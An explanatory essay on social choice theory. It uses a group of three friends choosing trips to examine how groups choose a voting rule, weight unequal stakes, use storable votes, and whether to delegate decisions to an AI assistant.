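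The restaurant vote described earlier shows how an ordinary rule fails when a group uses it to choose its voting rule. Suppose that group, 52% of whom preferred the Chinese restaurant, counts first choices to decide whether to keep that rule or switch to instant runoff. Counting first choices leads to the Indian restaurant, because the Chinese restaurant's two floors split its votes. Instant runoff combines those votes and leads to the Chinese restaurant. The 52% therefore vote for instant runoff, and the group switches.

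Koray shows that a rule passes every such test only if it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and follows unanimous preferences. Arrow's theorem then leaves only dictatorships. A follow-up paper, *Self-selective social choice functions*, adds a constitution that rules out inefficient rules before the group chooses. Someone would still have to get the group to accept the constitution.

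When ratings mean the same for every member, too many rules pass the test. The trip with the highest total among all the trips also has the highest total among any smaller set that includes it, so the additive rule always selects itself, apart from ties, whatever its rivals are. Least misery does too, for the same reason. The test eliminates nearly every rule based on rankings, but it doesn't help choose between two rating-based rules that pick different trips for the friends.

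### Choosing before anyone knows who gains

In the friends' table, everyone knows which trip each rule will produce. If the friends chose a rule before knowing that, they couldn't favor the rule that suited them. Douglas Rae suggested in 1969 that a group in this position does best with simple majority, and W. W. Badger and R. B. Curtis proved it in 1972.

Barbera and Jackson consider a future vote between keeping things as they are and making a change. Each member has some probability of wanting the change, independently of the others, and gets 1 if the group does what he or she wants and 0 if it doesn't. They give a short proof that simple majority maximizes the members' total expected satisfaction. Whatever the members turn out to want, choosing what the larger side wants satisfies the most people. Majority rule always does this, so no other rule can have a higher expected total.

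Suppose each of the three friends is equally likely to want a change or not. Under majority rule, each gets their preferred result 75% of the time. If the friends take turns deciding, each gets it about 67% of the time, because the decider always gets their preference and the other two get theirs half the time. If a change needs all three votes, each gets their preferred result 62.5% of the time.

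A stronger result holds when all the members are equally likely to want change. Majority is then everybody's favorite rule, even if each of them wants change only 1% of the time. This is because if, say, seven people out of ten want a change, each member is equally likely to be any of the ten, and so is more likely to be one of the seven than one of the other three.

The first problem for the three friends is that they know each other's preferences. If Ana and Ben always want hills and Cai always wants the coast, Cai can predict the result of majority rule without seeing any ratings.

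Counting every preference as 1 or 0 is a bigger problem, because it leaves out how strongly people feel. Suppose one of the friends sees the original table of ratings without knowing which column is theirs. Someone who cares only about getting a favorite chooses majority, because trip A offers a two-thirds chance of one. Someone who wants the highest average rating chooses the additive rule, because trip C averages 6.33 and the others 5.67 each. A very cautious person chooses least misery, because trip B has the best worst case. Not knowing which ratings are their own removes the temptation to favor themselves, but people can still disagree about how much risk to accept.

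Buchanan and Tullock, as summarized by Barbera and Jackson, hold that only unanimous agreement can ensure a proper improvement, because any other rule lets some people make others worse off. Unanimity can also end the regress of choosing a rule for choosing the rule. If all three friends like the same rule best, majority, the additive rule and least misery would all select it, so they don't need to decide how to choose.

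When the friends prefer different rules, unanimity gives much less guidance. Suppose they would stay at home without a rule, which each of them rates 0. Either least misery or the additive rule would then make all three better off, but Ana and Ben prefer least misery and Cai prefers the additive rule. Whoever minds staying at home least can hold out longest, as with an unlimited veto. Still, three friends can often reach full agreement by talking, and full agreement seems the best place for them to stop, though a club of forty would probably never reach it.

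### One rule for trips, another for changing the rule

Barbera and Jackson don't ask how a group gets its first rule. They ask which rules survive once the members can vote to replace them. In their model, a rule is the number of votes, $s$, that it takes to make a change. As in Rae's setting, member $i$ wants any given change with probability $p_i$. The member's chance of getting the preferred result is

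$$U_i(s) = p_i \Pr(\text{at least } s-1 \text{ others want it}) + (1-p_i)\Pr(\text{at most } s-1 \text{ others want it})$$

A rule is self-stable if a group using it to choose among rules would not replace it. If a change needs $s$ votes, this means that for every alternative, fewer than $s$ members prefer it to the current rule.

Suppose the friends go to the same cottage every year unless they vote for something new. Ana and Ben each want something new 80% of the time, and Cai does 20% of the time. The table shows how often each of them would get what they want.

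| Votes needed for something new | Ana or Ben | Cai |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 23% |
| 2 | 84% | 48% |
| 3 | 33% | 93% |

If the rule is two votes, only Cai wants to raise it to three, and one vote isn't enough. If the rule is three votes, Ana and Ben want to lower it to two, but they need Cai's vote. Both rules are self-stable, so the friends will keep whichever they start with. A one-vote rule won't last, since all three prefer two votes to one. It follows from Barbera and Jackson's results that simple majority is self-stable in every group of three.

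Larger groups may have no self-stable rule. Barbera and Jackson give an example with five members, whose chances of wanting change are 1/2 for three of them, 3/8 for the fourth and 3/16 for the fifth. When two votes are enough, the two members least likely to want change vote to raise the requirement to three. When three votes are required, the other three members lower it back to two. All five want to raise a requirement of one vote and lower a requirement of five, and four of them want to lower a requirement of four, so in theory the group would keep changing its rule forever.

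The amounts at stake make that less likely. Moving from two votes to three raises the two cautious members' chances of getting what they want by about 11 and 25 percentage points, respectively. The other three gain only about 0.2 points each by moving back to two. Real people would hardly call a vote over that, so the group would probably stay at three.

The remedy is to use a separate rule for changing the rule, as many constitutions do. Suppose ordinary decisions need $s$ votes and changing $s$ needs $S$ votes. Barbera and Jackson call the pair $(s, S)$ self-stable if, for every alternative to $s$, fewer than $S$ members prefer it. They prove that every group has a self-stable pair. Simple majority for ordinary decisions and unanimity for changing that rule is self-stable for every group, because at least one member doesn't want to raise the requirement above a majority and at least one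 doesn't want to lower it. Another self-stable pair sets $s$ to the median of the members' preferred numbers of votes and lets a majority change it.

The common arrangement of a majority for ordinary business and two-thirds for amendments can be unstable. In one of their examples, five of 16 members want change 1% of the time and eleven want it 99% of the time. The eleven are more than two-thirds of the members, so they could amend the rule, and they would all vote to let fewer than half the members make a change. A rule is even less stable when changing it is easier than using it. California used to require two-thirds of voters to approve school bonds, but a majority could change that requirement through a ballot proposition. In 2000 they lowered it to 55%, with 53.4% of the vote. The United States Senate makes its rules harder to change. Shepsle (2016) notes that a rule change there takes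 a majority to pass but two-thirds to close the debate.

For the three friends, this suggests choosing trips by majority and changing that rule only if all three agree. They would need to settle this early. Barbera and Jackson show that once members know what they want in a vote between two options, no vote on the rule can change the result. Supporters of the change will keep the rule if they have enough votes to win under it, and if they don't, opponents can stop them from lowering the requirement.

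The arrangement could still be bad for Cai. If Ana and Ben always want hills, majority voting with a unanimous amendment rule is stable, and Cai can never get out of it. Barbera and Jackson say they aren't trying to show which constitutions are better. They also have to stop the regress by assumption. A group could have a rule for changing $S$, and another for changing that rule, but in their model $S$ covers all the higher levels.

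### Counting what each member's rule would choose

The friends may not need to agree on a rule if their different rules lead to the same trip. In 2005 Dietrich, in *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial*, built a method on this idea. He assumes that the group's own views about procedure should determine how it combines its wishes, and that each member thinks one procedure is right. Let $x$ be the group's preference profile and $f_i$ the procedure that member $i$ thinks is right. The legitimacy of an option $y$ is the number of members whose procedure selects it:

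$$L(y) = \#\{\, i : f_i(x) = y \,\}$$

The group takes the option with the highest number. Dietrich calls this the counting rule.

Suppose Ana thinks majority rule is right, Ben thinks everyone should be able to strike one trip, and Cai thinks least misery is right. Ana's rule selects trip A, while Ben's and Cai's rules select trip B. B wins two to one, although no two of them agree on a rule and B is nobody's favorite trip.

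Voting on the procedures can give a different result. In one of Dietrich's examples, 14 of 30 people favor counting first choices, 8 favor the Borda count and 8 favor instant runoff. Counting first choices would win a vote among the procedures, and it elects candidate 1. But the Borda count and instant runoff both elect candidate 2, so candidate 2 has a legitimacy of 16 and candidate 1 has 14. If more than half the group favors one procedure, voting on the procedures and choosing the most legitimate candidate always give the same result.

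Dietrich defends the counting rule with a theorem similar to May's theorem about majority. He proves that it is the only decision rule that meets four conditions:

- It works for any preferences and any procedures that the members submit, as long as each procedure gives a result for those preferences.
- It doesn't matter who submitted which procedure.
- If an option is winning or tied, and one more member switches to a procedure that selects it, it wins outright.
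- Only the options that the procedures select count, and the rule treats all options alike.

The last condition causes trouble when there is a tie. Suppose Ana favors majority, Ben least misery and Cai the additive rule, and each rule picks a different trip. The counting rule then gives a three-way tie, which Dietrich suggests breaking by drawing lots. He also describes three people whose procedures select building two houses, one house and no house. One house looks like the compromise, since it is closer to each of the others than they are to each other. The fourth condition forbids taking that closeness into account, so he restricts his argument to decisions where nobody can properly say which options are close together. This excludes cases like friends choosing how many nights to stay, who would do better to take the middle number.

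The method also depends on honesty. If the friends can see the ratings, Ana and Ben can submit majority because it gives them A, and Cai can submit the additive rule because it gives C. Once everyone does this, counting procedures is the same as counting first choices, so a method meant to avoid imposing a rule becomes majority rule. Dietrich suggests asking for the procedures once, before anyone knows what the decisions will be. He would also allow a group to exclude dictatorships, since members might be tempted to name themselves dictator.

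Many people have never thought about which procedure is right, and Dietrich concedes that his assumption is probably unrealistic outside committees that discuss procedures. He also considers the objection that his method depends only on results. A dictator who always did what the majority wanted would satisfy the method, yet a group of democrats might still object. An assistant that happened to choose trip B would also satisfy it, even if it had never considered anyone's procedure.

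### Picking the rule whose results are steadiest

Berker and colleagues propose choosing the rule by calculation. Their method, Aggregation by Consistency, splits the voters at random into two groups and applies each candidate rule to both. It measures how much the two rankings disagree, counting 1 for each pair of options ranked in opposite orders and 1/2 for each pair tied in either ranking. The method picks the rule with the least disagreement on average. The idea comes from fields such as peer review, where organizers take it as a bad sign if two panels reading the same papers accept different ones.

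In one of their examples, a third of the voters rank three options $a$, $b$, $c$, a third rank them $a$, $c$, $b$, and a third rank them $b$, $c$, $a$. Counting first places works better here than counting last places. Two-thirds of the voters put $a$ first, a third put $b$ first and nobody puts $c$ first, so two random halves of the voters tend to agree on the order, at least about $c$. Each option is last equally often, so any order based on last places depends only on how the voters happened to be split.

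With three friends, each split is much cruder. A coin toss assigns each friend to a side, so a quarter of the time all three land on the same side, and the empty side counts as a complete tie. The table shows the disagreement when the method uses their ratings.

| Split | Counting first choices | Additive rule | Least misery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana alone | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben alone | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Cai alone | 2 | 3 | 3 |
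| All three together | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average | 1.375 | 2.625 | 2.125 |

The method chooses counting first choices, so the friends go on trip A, which Cai would hate. It chooses this rule partly because one person's first choice leaves the other two trips tied, and the method penalizes a tie less than a contradiction. Adding the friends' ratings does as badly as possible, because each friend's ratings alone rank the trips in the exact reverse of the order that the other two friends' ratings give together. This result may show that the friends disagree, but it doesn't show that adding their ratings is unfair.

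The method makes more sense when there are many voters and they represent a larger population. Berker and colleagues tested it on 25 instant-runoff elections in American cities. In 21 of them, at least one rule gave the same ranking for both halves of the voters in every split they tried, though the rule varied between elections. In peer review, it matters whether another set of reviewers would have reached the same conclusion. The friends are deciding only for themselves, so it doesn't matter what three other people would have chosen.

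Groups of any size face other limits. Somebody has to draw up the list of candidate rules. Moving an option up in some members' rankings can make it do worse, because the method may switch to another rule. If the list includes every rule that gives options points for their positions in members' rankings, even checking whether one of them would make two given halves agree perfectly is NP-complete. This means no known algorithm does it quickly in every case, though random sampling works well in practice.

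The same problem arises in choosing a method for picking rules. Berker and colleagues consider many such methods, including ones that pick the rule with the best results for the voters by some measure, and they need tests to compare them. One test is that reversing everyone's ranking should reverse the chosen rule. Another is that the method should choose counting first places when everything below first place is random. A third is that a rule chosen separately for two groups should also be chosen for the combined group. They prove that no method that treats voters alike can pass all three, and they give up the third. That is a sensible choice, but another group could reasonably choose differently.

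### Conventions, defaults and trial periods

Most groups avoid the regress by following a convention instead of choosing a rule. They vote by show of hands because they did so last time, or the person who organizes the trip decides. A convention nobody chose can still be good, since having some rule is often worth more than having the best one. It works as long as members know about it and could object. If Cai doesn't know about the convention, Cai's silence is little evidence of agreement.

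A default built into an assistant works similarly, except that the rule comes from the developer rather than the group's history. It helps that the developer has no stake in whether the friends go sailing, but a default still favors some kinds of members over others.

A trial period would let the friends try a rule without having to agree that it is the right one. Suppose they use majority rule for five film nights, always choosing between two films. If each friend is equally likely to prefer either film, independently of the others, a given friend has about a 1.6% chance of losing at least four of the five votes. If Cai loses four or five, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, and the friends have learned something about majority rule that they may not have known when they agreed to it.

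At the end of the trial, though, everybody knows who has done well. If a majority can renew the rule, Ana and Ben will probably renew it. Requiring all three to agree gives Cai some power, but the friends have to decide beforehand what happens if somebody refuses. They could list three rules they can all tolerate, draw lots for the order, and move on to the next whenever someone objects. Drawing lots is a second-level rule too, but it is easier to accept than most because nobody can tell whom it will favor.

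### Whether delegating ends the regress

A group that leaves the decision to the assistant's judgment doesn't choose a rule, but it still has to choose to rely on the assistant. If Ana and Ben want to and Cai doesn't, the friends need a way to settle that. If two votes are enough, they are using majority rule and Cai is bound by the result, and if Ana types the request without asking the others, she has decided for everyone.

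If the friends ask the assistant to choose the rule, its choice will depend on how the developer trained it, what the people who rated its answers liked, and how Ana worded the request. The models in Du's audit leaned towards different options when the user let them decide how to combine the preferences. If the friends know about such differences, Cai can ask for the assistant that tends to protect the least satisfied person, and Ana for the one that tends to go for the highest total. They would then be arguing about the rule again when they chose an assistant.

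Defenders of assistant judgment can reply that the friends only need to agree once, on whether to delegate. Because that is a yes-or-no question, the vote can't end in a cycle where every option loses to another, or be split between similar options, as a vote on a long list of rules can. The same agreement can also cover films, restaurants and trips, which might otherwise each need a different rule. And members may accept an assistant more readily than a rule because they can't tell in advance who will lose.

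The friends' ratings give this reply some support. If they think the assistant is equally likely to choose any of the three trips, Ana's expected rating is 6.7, Ben's is 5.7 and Cai's is 5.3. All three would rather delegate than stay at home. Cai would also much rather delegate than accept majority rule, which gives Cai a 0. But drawing lots among the three rules would give them the same expected ratings without requiring anyone to trust an assistant. Delegation is the better way to stop only if the assistant chooses better than chance, for instance by finding a trip they all like.

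An agreement to delegate can also hide a disagreement. Ana may say yes because she expects the assistant to see how much she loves sailing, while Cai may say yes expecting it to rule out boats. The first difficult trip will expose the difference. Agreeing on a rule takes longer partly because it brings out such differences earlier. Before delegating, the friends could get some of that benefit by asking the assistant what it would have chosen in two or three of their past decisions, so that they know a little more about what they are agreeing to.

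Dietrich's method allows limited delegation, because it works the same way if the views about procedure come from a committee elected by the group instead of from every member. Before anyone has rated a trip, the friends could ask several assistants which rule suits a group like theirs, and then take the trip that most of those rules select. They would still have to agree on which assistants to ask and how to describe the group, but these are smaller questions than who should win, and three people who want to go away together can probably settle them.

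## When members have unequal stakes

Suppose the friends are choosing between two trips, X and Y. Ana and Ben would each gain 1 from going on X instead of Y, and Cai would gain 3 from Y. A majority vote picks X, and the group gains a total of 2. If their votes are weighted 1, 1 and 3, Y wins 3 to 2 and the group gains 3.

The weights work here because they match the stakes exactly. Usually nobody knows the exact gains before a vote, but people often have a rough idea of who has more to win or lose. In a choice between two options, weights based on that rough idea are enough to improve on equal votes.

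### Votes weighted by expected stakes

Let $a_i$ be how much member $i$ gains from X, on average, on the occasions when he or she prefers X. Let $b_i$ be the average gain from Y when he or she prefers Y. Once everyone has voted, the best estimate of how much more the group would gain from X than from Y is

$$\sum_{i \text{ voted } X} a_i \;-\; \sum_{i \text{ voted } Y} b_i$$

The group should take X if this is positive and Y if it is negative. For every possible set of votes, this rule picks the option with the higher expected total, so no other rule that uses only the votes can do better on average. If a member has as much at stake either way, $a_i$ and $b_i$ are equal, and the group should weight that member's vote by that amount.

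Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, prove this for unions of countries whose representatives vote on behalf of their citizens. Azrieli (2015), in *The Price of “One Person, One Vote”*, derives it for people voting for themselves. Azrieli and Kim (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules*, show that the weighted vote remains the best rule even when members can be asked each time how strongly they feel, if the rule must make honesty in everyone's interest. Someone who wants X will report whatever number makes X most likely, so a rule that rewards honesty has to give mild and keen supporters the same influence on average.

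The result assumes that there are two options, nobody pays anybody else, and gains to different people can be added together. It also assumes that members' preferences are independent, so one person's vote isn't evidence of another's stake. That last assumption often fails among friends. If Ben votes against the boat because of a storm forecast, Cai's seasickness probably matters more than usual. Barberà and Jackson note that when preferences aren't independent, the best rule is much more complicated than a set of weights.

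Stakes can also depend on which way a member votes. Suppose Ana and Ben each have 2 at stake in whether to take a boat trip. Cai gains 1 from the trip in years when a boat appeals and loses 6 in years when it doesn't. If Cai votes against the boat, the 6 outweighs Ana and Ben's combined 4. If Cai votes for it, the boat needs one more vote. So the best rule is a majority vote in which Cai can also veto the boat. Barberà and Jackson describe a similar rule for three countries and compare it to the vetoes in the United Nations Security Council.

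When each of three members has a fixed amount at stake, whichever option they favor, weighting votes by stake seldom changes the result, because any two members usually still outvote the third, as with the weighted shares described earlier. The result changes only if one member has more at stake than the other two combined, and then that member decides alone.

Azrieli measures the loss from equal votes by the chosen option's lead, meaning the group's total gain from that option minus its total gain from the other. If the friends have stakes of 1, 1 and 3 and each is equally likely to prefer either trip, the average lead is 3 with weighted votes and 2.5 with equal votes, a loss of one-sixth. If each friend instead has a 90% chance of preferring the same trip, the loss falls to about 4%, because they seldom disagree. Azrieli proves that the loss grows as stakes become more unequal when members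 are all equally likely to prefer a given option and have the same stake whichever option they prefer. When some members are more likely than others to prefer it, the loss doesn't always grow.

### Whether a larger stake should mean more say

Ana and Ben need a reason beyond a higher total to accept that Cai decides. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey offer one in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), where they propose that power in any decision should be proportional to the stakes of the people it affects. They mean effects on a person's interests, broadly understood as how well that person's life goes. Strong feelings don't count as stakes, so Ana gets no extra votes for being passionate about sailing.

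They give three arguments. First, letting two people who barely care about the result override someone it badly affects shows that person little respect, even though equal votes are supposed to express equal respect. Second, giving people more power over what affects them most lets them run more of their own lives. In the extreme case, where a decision affects only one person, such as what to believe, nearly everyone agrees that the person should have all the power. The third argument is about results, and they support it with a theorem.

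The theorem requires separate weights for every pair of options. A member's weight is how much better one option is than the other for that member's interests. Suppose Ana rates Thai food 10, pizza 5 and curry 0. Ben rates pizza 6, curry 5 and Thai 4, and Cai rates curry 6, Thai 5 and pizza 4. With equal votes, these preferences form the circle described earlier, in which a majority always prefers some other dinner. With weights, Thai beats curry by 10 to 2, because Ana's weight is 10 and Ben's and Cai's are 1 each. Thai also beats pizza by 6 to 2, so there is no longer a circle and the friends eat Thai.

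That result matches the additive rule, but the method can also give priority to people who would do badly. Brighouse and Fleurbaey do this by transforming the ratings before taking differences, so that a point counts for more near the bottom of the scale. In the friends' original table of three trips, taking the square root of each rating still selects trip C, with 7.4 against 7.1 for B. Using −1 divided by the rating gives much stronger priority to low ratings, and B wins. The group has to decide how strong that priority should be.

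Defenders of equal votes start from a similar idea of equality. *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making* bases its decision method on giving each individual's opinion equal weight, and quotes the political theorist Robert Dahl on the "intrinsically equal worth" of all human beings. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also believe in equal worth, but they don't think it requires equal votes when some people have much more to lose.

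A practical argument for equal votes seems harder to answer. Weighted votes require somebody to measure the stakes, and people with influence tend to judge their own stakes to be large. Azrieli recounts that in ancient Rome the votes of richer citizens counted for more, on the reasoning that they had more at stake. In the friends' case, Ana might argue that the person who pays has the most at stake, and Cai that the person who gets seasick does. With equal votes, they don't need to settle this. Even people who want weights disagree about how to set them. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, argue that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's weights are open to serious objections and defend a different criterion.

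Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept equal votes when stakes are roughly equal, which they think is true of general elections. They also refuse to grade adults by moral competence, because there is no publicly acceptable way to do so and a low grade would be humiliating. A similar caution about stakes would suit friends, who could vote equally unless one person plainly has far more to lose than the others. In a group of three, weights would rarely change the result otherwise.

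### Weights that follow facts

The easiest way to weight members' preferences is by facts the group can look up, such as who is paying, who has to sleep next to the road or who lives closest to a proposed park. Members can't easily fake these facts. Shareholders, for example, usually get votes in proportion to the shares they own. But each fact measures only one kind of stake. Ana may pay 60% of the cost of a house and hardly notice the money, while Ben pays 20% and has to give up something else to afford his share.

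The weight of someone who speaks for several people depends on how much those people agree. Suppose Cai votes on behalf of a household of three, while Ana and Ben vote for themselves. It seems natural to give Cai three votes. In Barberà and Jackson's example, though, the three have independent tastes and the representative votes with the household's majority. All three agree only a quarter of the time. Otherwise they split two to one, a surplus of one person. The average surplus, and so the best weight for the household, is

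$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 3 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times 1 = 1.5$$

With weights of 1, 1 and 1.5, any two voters together outweigh the third, so one vote each is best. If the household always agrees, Cai's weight is 3, more than the other two combined, and Cai should decide. An assistant arranging a trip for two couples and a single friend could ask whether each couple wants the same thing before counting their votes.

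Kwiek (2017), in *Efficient Voting with Penalties*, considers when it is worth finding out how much each member cares. Penalties can reveal this, because only people with a lot at stake will accept one to get extra weight. For example, the friends could let someone double their vote by promising to do all the cooking. The penalty is a waste in itself, and Kwiek finds that weights fixed in advance are better when members care to a fairly similar degree, while penalties become worthwhile when the degree varies a lot.

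### Asking for numbers while treating everyone alike

Some groups don't want to give any particular member a heavier vote but still want strong preferences to count. In *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025) study rules that treat all members alike and take into account how strongly they say they feel, without rewarding lies. When the choice is between two options, such a rule can't improve on counting votes in a group of two, but it sometimes can in a group of three or more.

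In the researchers' example, two members each have about an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 100 from some change, and a third has about an even chance of gaining or losing 1. If the rule only counts votes, the best threshold is unanimity, because a single objection may mean a loss of 100. The average total gain is then about 2.6. The researchers' rule raises it to about 5 by also making the change when the first two members each report a gain of 10 and the third reports a loss of 1.

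The third member now has a reason to write −100 instead of −1. To remove that reason, the rule also makes the change when all three members report −100, a combination that almost never arises honestly. Exaggerating then leaves the third member's chance of getting the change at one in four, the same as before. But under this rule, if three friends all said they would hate a week on a boat, the rule would choose the boat. It also requires everyone to know how likely each kind of report is, which is a lot to ask of friends. Azrieli and colleagues accept that no such rule could make honesty the best policy whatever the others did.

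Ratings can do more when there are at least three options. Kim (2013), in *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules*, shows that some rule can then use the intensity of members' preferences, give members reason to report them honestly, and produce a higher total benefit than any rule based only on rankings. A member who exaggerates the value of their second choice may get it instead of their first, which can discourage exaggeration.

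### Saving votes for the decisions that matter

A group that makes many decisions together can learn how much each one matters to its members by seeing when they save their votes. In *Storable votes*, Casella (2005) proposes giving each member one vote per meeting, which they can use or save. A member who cares little about today's decision can abstain and cast two votes at the next meeting, or abstain again and cast three at the one after.

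Suppose the friends choose between hills and coast on three weekends. Ana and Ben always want hills and Cai always wants the coast, but how much they care varies.

| Weekend | Ana's gain from hills | Ben's gain from hills | Cai's gain from coast | Votes cast by Ana, Ben, Cai | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Hills |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1, 1, 0 | Hills |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1, 1, 3 | Coast |

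With ordinary voting they would go to the hills every time and gain 9 in total. With saved votes they gain 12, because Cai wins the weekend that matters most to Cai, without having to describe or prove how much it matters.

The outcome depends on Ana and Ben not coordinating, and everyone can see that Cai is saving votes. If only Ana votes on the first weekend and only Ben on the second, hills still wins both times, and they each reach the third weekend with two votes, enough to outvote Cai by 4 to 3. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2005), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, conclude more hopefully that a minority can win occasionally by concentrating its votes. If the three friends always split the same way, though, Cai's chance of winning would depend partly on Ana and Ben not trying too hard to prevent it.

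Casella works out the best strategy for two voters facing two decisions. Each should vote on the first decision only if they care about it more than average, and otherwise save the vote for the second. If strength of preference is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the cutoff is 0.5. Measured against tossing a coin, the scheme improves on ordinary voting by an eighth, and any shared cutoff strictly between 0 and 1 gives some improvement.

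*An experimental study of storable votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) tested a version of the scheme on 182 students in groups of two, three or six. Each group made two or three decisions in a row. Every student had one ordinary vote per decision and as many bonus votes as there were decisions. For each decision, a computer gave each student a random value between −100 and 100, and students earned money in proportion to the values of the decisions that went their way. Most groups of students repeated this 30 times.

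The table shows the scores that theory predicts for the groups. A score of 0 means a coin toss settles every disagreement, and 100 means the side with more at stake always wins.

| Members | Decisions | Ordinary voting | Storable votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 37 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 53 |
| 3 | 2 | 86 | 80–86 |
| 3 | 3 | 86 | 81 |
| 6 | 2 | 81 | 87 |
| 6 | 3 | 81 | 86 |

The students' results matched these predictions almost perfectly. Nearly all the students spent more votes when they cared more, although few used the best cutoffs. So the scheme seems to work for people who follow this obvious strategy.

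In theory, storable votes give a group of three no gain over ordinary voting. They help groups of two or six by sensibly breaking the ties that ordinary voting often produces, but three people never tie, and the majority usually has more at stake in total. The predicted score rises to 89 if the three members agree on cutoffs together instead of each doing what is best for themselves. With two decisions, each member would spend one bonus vote on the first if it matters more than 50 out of 100 to them, and none otherwise. An assistant could suggest this, though a member might be tempted to break the agreement.

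These predictions assume that everyone is equally likely to want either option each time. Cai always wants the coast, so the predictions are of little use in Cai's case, where the alternative is to lose every weekend.

According to Casella and colleagues, Jackson and Sonnenschein have designed more complex rules for linking decisions, which approach the best possible total as the number of linked decisions grows. In a simple version for friends, each person would get two "this really matters" labels for every ten decisions, and a labeled vote would count three times. Cai could then win two weekends out of ten, if Ana and Ben used their labels on other weekends. The limit makes claims about what matters believable, because a label Cai uses on a film is no longer available for a holiday.

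Vote budgets work well when a member's stakes vary from one decision to the next, but not when a member has a lot at stake in every decision. Someone with a severe allergy needs a safe restaurant every time the group eats out, and would soon run out of votes.

### What an assistant can infer from conversation

An assistant can use evidence that votes don't contain. It could notice that Cai has mentioned boats in connection with a hospital visit, that Ben asks about the price of everything, or that Ana has called this her last free summer. It can also ask about trade-offs, such as whether Cai would rather stay at home than go on the boat. If so, avoiding the boat matters at least as much to Cai as having a holiday at all. People can usually answer a question like that more easily than they can choose a number for how strongly they feel.

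How accurate must the guesses be? Suppose that on each occasion one of the three friends, and not always the same one, has $s$ at stake and the other two have 1 each. Each is equally likely to want either of two options. The assistant guesses who has the large stake and lets that person decide. A correct guess gives an average lead of $s$, and a wrong one gives an average lead of 1. Equal votes give $(s+2)/2$. If the assistant is right with probability $q$, its judgment is better than equal votes only when

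$$q > \frac{s}{2(s-1)}$$

| Largest stake, when the others have 1 each | How often the assistant must be right |
|---|---|
| 2 | Always, and then it only matches equal votes |
| 3 | More than 75% of the time |
| 5 | More than 63% |
| 10 | More than 56% |

So guessing members' stakes helps most when the inequality is large, which is also when it should be easiest to spot. The assistant could let the majority decide unless it is confident that one person has several times as much at stake as the others.

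Zheng and colleagues' tests with reworded travel plans give some reason for doubt. The weights one language model gave the travelers typically shifted by about 5% of their average in groups of two and 11% in groups of eight. The greater instability in larger groups came mainly from changes to how the plan discussed the travelers, such as where it put the evidence about them, and hardly at all from formatting.

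Shifts of this size would rarely make the model pick the wrong friend when one stake is five times the others. But a model could give exactly the same weights every time and still be wrong about Cai. To check an assistant's accuracy, the friends could each answer a few trade-off questions privately, ask the assistant to predict the answers from the chat, and compare its predictions with their answers. It would be sensible to try this first on a small decision, such as choosing a restaurant.

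### Comparing one person's gain with another's

All of this assumes that a gain of 3 for Cai is three times a gain of 1 for Ana, but no measurement establishes that ratio. People can compare their own gains because they can choose between them, but nobody can choose between having Ana's week on a boat as Ana and having Cai's week by the sea as Cai.

A rule compares members' stakes by convention. The additive rule treats every point in the friends' original table as equal. Ana's ratings run from 5 to 9 and Cai's from 0 to 10, so under this rule Cai has two and a half times as much at stake as Ana, and trip C wins. If the friends instead rescale everyone's ratings so that each person's favorite is worth 1 and least favorite 0, the totals become 2 for A, 1.1 for B and 1 for C, and A wins. This convention assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. Saved votes make much the same assumption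 over a series of decisions, because everyone gets the same budget.

Money is another convention. Azrieli interprets a member's intensity as willingness to pay. If Ana would pay $100 to go on the boat and Ben would pay $30 to avoid it, Ana's preference is stronger when measured in money. But if Ana earns $50 an hour and Ben earns $10, she would be giving up two hours' pay and he would be giving up three, so Ben's preference is stronger when measured in hours of work. Neither unit is more objective, but the choice of unit determines whether the group goes on the boat.

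Barberà and Jackson avoid the problem in part of their work by counting every voter's gain as plus or minus one. They defend this as practical and as a way of treating people equally. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think comparisons of stakes have to come from a theory of justice, which specifies which interests matter and how much priority the worse-off deserve. On their view, measuring stakes already requires a judgment about fairness.

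An assistant that writes "Cai's seasickness outweighs Ana's wish to sail" has also compared the two, but without stating a unit or a theory of justice. Its training has probably given it some tendency to favor comfort over excitement, or health over money. Friends can argue about a convention because they can see it. They could argue about the assistant's comparison too if they asked it to be explicit, for example "I treated a week of seasickness as three times as bad as missing a week of sailing." Ana may reply that it's more like twice. At two to one, Ben's mild preference for the boat would tip the balance, and the assistant would have no reason to override a majority that includes her.

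### Needs without numbers

Suppose the friends bring along Cai's grandmother, who has dementia. If asked to rate three trips from 0 to 10, she would leave the form blank or give meaningless numbers, and the additive rule would count either as her preferences. Yet she may have the most at stake, since an unfamiliar room at night could frighten her badly.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey start from the principle that everyone's interests deserve effective representation in proportion to their stakes, which they treat as more basic than voting. People should represent themselves where they can. Otherwise, a trustee should take over the part of their share that they can't use. The trustee should be whoever is most likely to judge their interests correctly, and may differ between kinds of decision.

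Cai is the obvious trustee for the grandmother, but Cai also wants the coast. If Cai rates the trips for both of them, the friends can't tell whether the grandmother's points reflect her needs or Cai's preference. They could instead ask her regular carer, who isn't coming, to describe what she needs. A description is more useful than ratings because an assistant can check it against the bookings. "She needs to sleep near someone she knows" rules out some rooms, and "no long journeys" rules out some trips. The assistant has no stake in which trip is chosen, but it shouldn't be the trustee because it has never met her.

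Judgment also helps in less dramatic cases. Ben might know that he dreads the ski trip but not whether to rate that dread a 2 or a 4. An assistant can ask whether he dreads the cold, the cost or the company, and may find that the problem disappears if he doesn't have to ski.

### Needs that a member has to hide

Other members know their number or reason but can't safely share it. Ben may be in debt, or Cai may be pregnant and not ready to say so. A rule that requires no reasons protects them better than judgment, which works best with the information they want to hide. With a strike or three saved votes, Cai can keep the group off the boat without giving a reason, though the others will notice that it matters to Cai.

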